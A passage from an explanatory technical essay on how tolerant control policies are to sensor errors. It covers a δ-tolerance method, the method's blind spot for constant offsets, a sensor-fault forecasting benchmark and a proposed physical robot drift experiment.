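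The faster version of the algorithm lets the sensor's errors depend on the controller's memory. The slower version requires the same error probabilities whenever the state and action are the same, which is more like a lasting fault. The faster version solved a problem with 16,385 states in about 31 minutes, while the slower one took about three and a half hours for 6,273 states and ran out of memory on another problem with only 14. The faster version can underestimate the tolerance for lasting faults but never overestimates it. In a small rover example, its limit was 0.1006, compared with 0.1078 for the slower version.

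Tolerance differs greatly between tasks. In a standard puzzle where an agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, a δ of 0.003 was enough to reduce the return by 5%. In another, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, the same loss required a δ of 0.14.

The case studies show why an engineer might want this number. Two policies for inspecting manufactured parts both accepted about 1 in 100 faulty parts, but one relied on a machine with 99% accuracy and the other allowed for about 90%. The second policy tolerated much more measurement error, which a test with working machines would not have revealed. In a model of cancer testing, Kraske and colleagues found that the policy could lose at most about 48 of its 98.5 quality-adjusted life years, however inaccurate the test became. A rover that had to choose between a long route and a shortcut that might contain impassable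 sand could tolerate a δ of 0.2 if the engineer accepted a 20% lower return. The rover got stuck when errors made impassable sand look good, but it still arrived by the long route when errors made good sand look impassable.

The method can give a misleading answer for a constant offset. Kraske and colleagues assume that any reading with zero probability in the expected model remains impossible. In a fully observed maze, a robot in column 3 reads "column 3" with probability 1, so the method rules out every other reading. It would then return δ = 1, the highest possible tolerance, even for a policy that would fail under a two-column offset. The engineer could avoid this by giving every wrong reading a small probability. But a two-column offset moves nearly all the probability from one reading to another, so only a δ close to 1 would cover it. A δ that large also covers almost every other sensor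 fault.

A similar search over offsets directly, which Kraske and colleagues do not propose, could find the largest B at which the policy still performs acceptably under every constant offset of up to B columns. Raising B only adds offsets, so the halving procedure remains valid. An eight-by-eight maze has at most 15 × 15 = 225 whole-cell offsets to test. Exact calculation would be harder for Maze2D, where dividing each of the four state variables into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million states. An engineer could instead run the policy in a simulator under a sample of offsets, but this would not guarantee acceptable performance under every offset.

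### Benchmarks with recorded data and artificial faults

An engineer needs to know how far sensors drift in practice to choose a realistic B. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data on air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic, but the faults are artificial. Eight types of fault, including drift, noise, stuck sensors and missing data, alter the past readings that a forecasting model receives and leave the future values unchanged.

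Windmann and colleagues model drift as a shift of up to 0.75 standard deviations that lasts for the whole 96-hour input. For readings spread evenly over a range, the largest shift is about 22% of that range, roughly comparable to the quarter-scale offsets in the FORL tests. This similarity doesn't show that either size is realistic, because Windmann and colleagues chose their limits to make datasets comparable and did not estimate them from how often such faults occur.

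They also found that Chronos-2, a large forecasting model used without further training, did no better than repeating the last value on two of the four datasets, even with clean inputs. On the other two, it had the largest worst-case loss of accuracy under faults. FORL uses a different model, Lag-Llama, also without further training. Ada and colleagues do not compare it with reusing the last known offset, so it is unclear whether the forecaster does better. Reusing the offset could be a strong alternative for exchange rates, which often change little from one day to the next and on which FORL had its lowest scores in most tasks.

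The benchmark leaves out closed-loop effects, in which a false reading leads to an action that changes later readings, so it can help an engineer choose a forecaster but can't test a whole controller. Windmann and colleagues say that use in a specific system requires validation against that system's recorded faults.

### An experiment with physical drift

A better test would use a physical robot whose sensors drift through ordinary use. The experimenters would calibrate the robot, record a log and train several base policies, such as DQL and RORL, on that log. The robot would then work for a few months. Every evening, an external system such as motion capture would measure the true sensor errors. Every method would receive these measurements on the same schedule, for example once a week.

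Each day, the robot would run every method from the same starting positions, in random order so that no method always runs when the motors are warm. The methods should include using raw readings, correcting them with the last known offset, correcting them with the forecast alone, FORL, and updating the policy's weights, each tested with every base policy where possible. If the last known offset did as well as FORL, the forecaster and diffusion model would not be worth using. If RORL on raw readings did as well as FORL, the drift would be too small to need correction. If updating the weights did better on days with scaling errors or a displaced camera, that would support changing the policy when the fault isn't additive.

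The experimenters could also replay the recorded sensor errors in a simulator of the same robot. If the methods ranked the same there as on the physical robot, simulation with realistic drift would be a reasonable way to choose between them. A different ranking would suggest that the simulator omits something important, such as drift that depends on the robot's actions.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends that operating records include the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any human intervention and the verified outcome. It also warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for machine deterioration that should be repaired, such as a loose camera mount. The experiment should therefore record the estimated offset for each method that produces one, and check whether a growing estimate would have prompted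 a repair in time.

The results should include the worst runs as well as the averages. A method that scores 80 on 19 days and 0 on the twentieth has a higher average (76) than one that scores 70 every day, but its one failure could destroy the robot. Detecting rare failures also requires a long trial. If a method has an independent 5% chance of failing each day, a 20-day trial has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and it takes 59 days to bring that chance below 5%.
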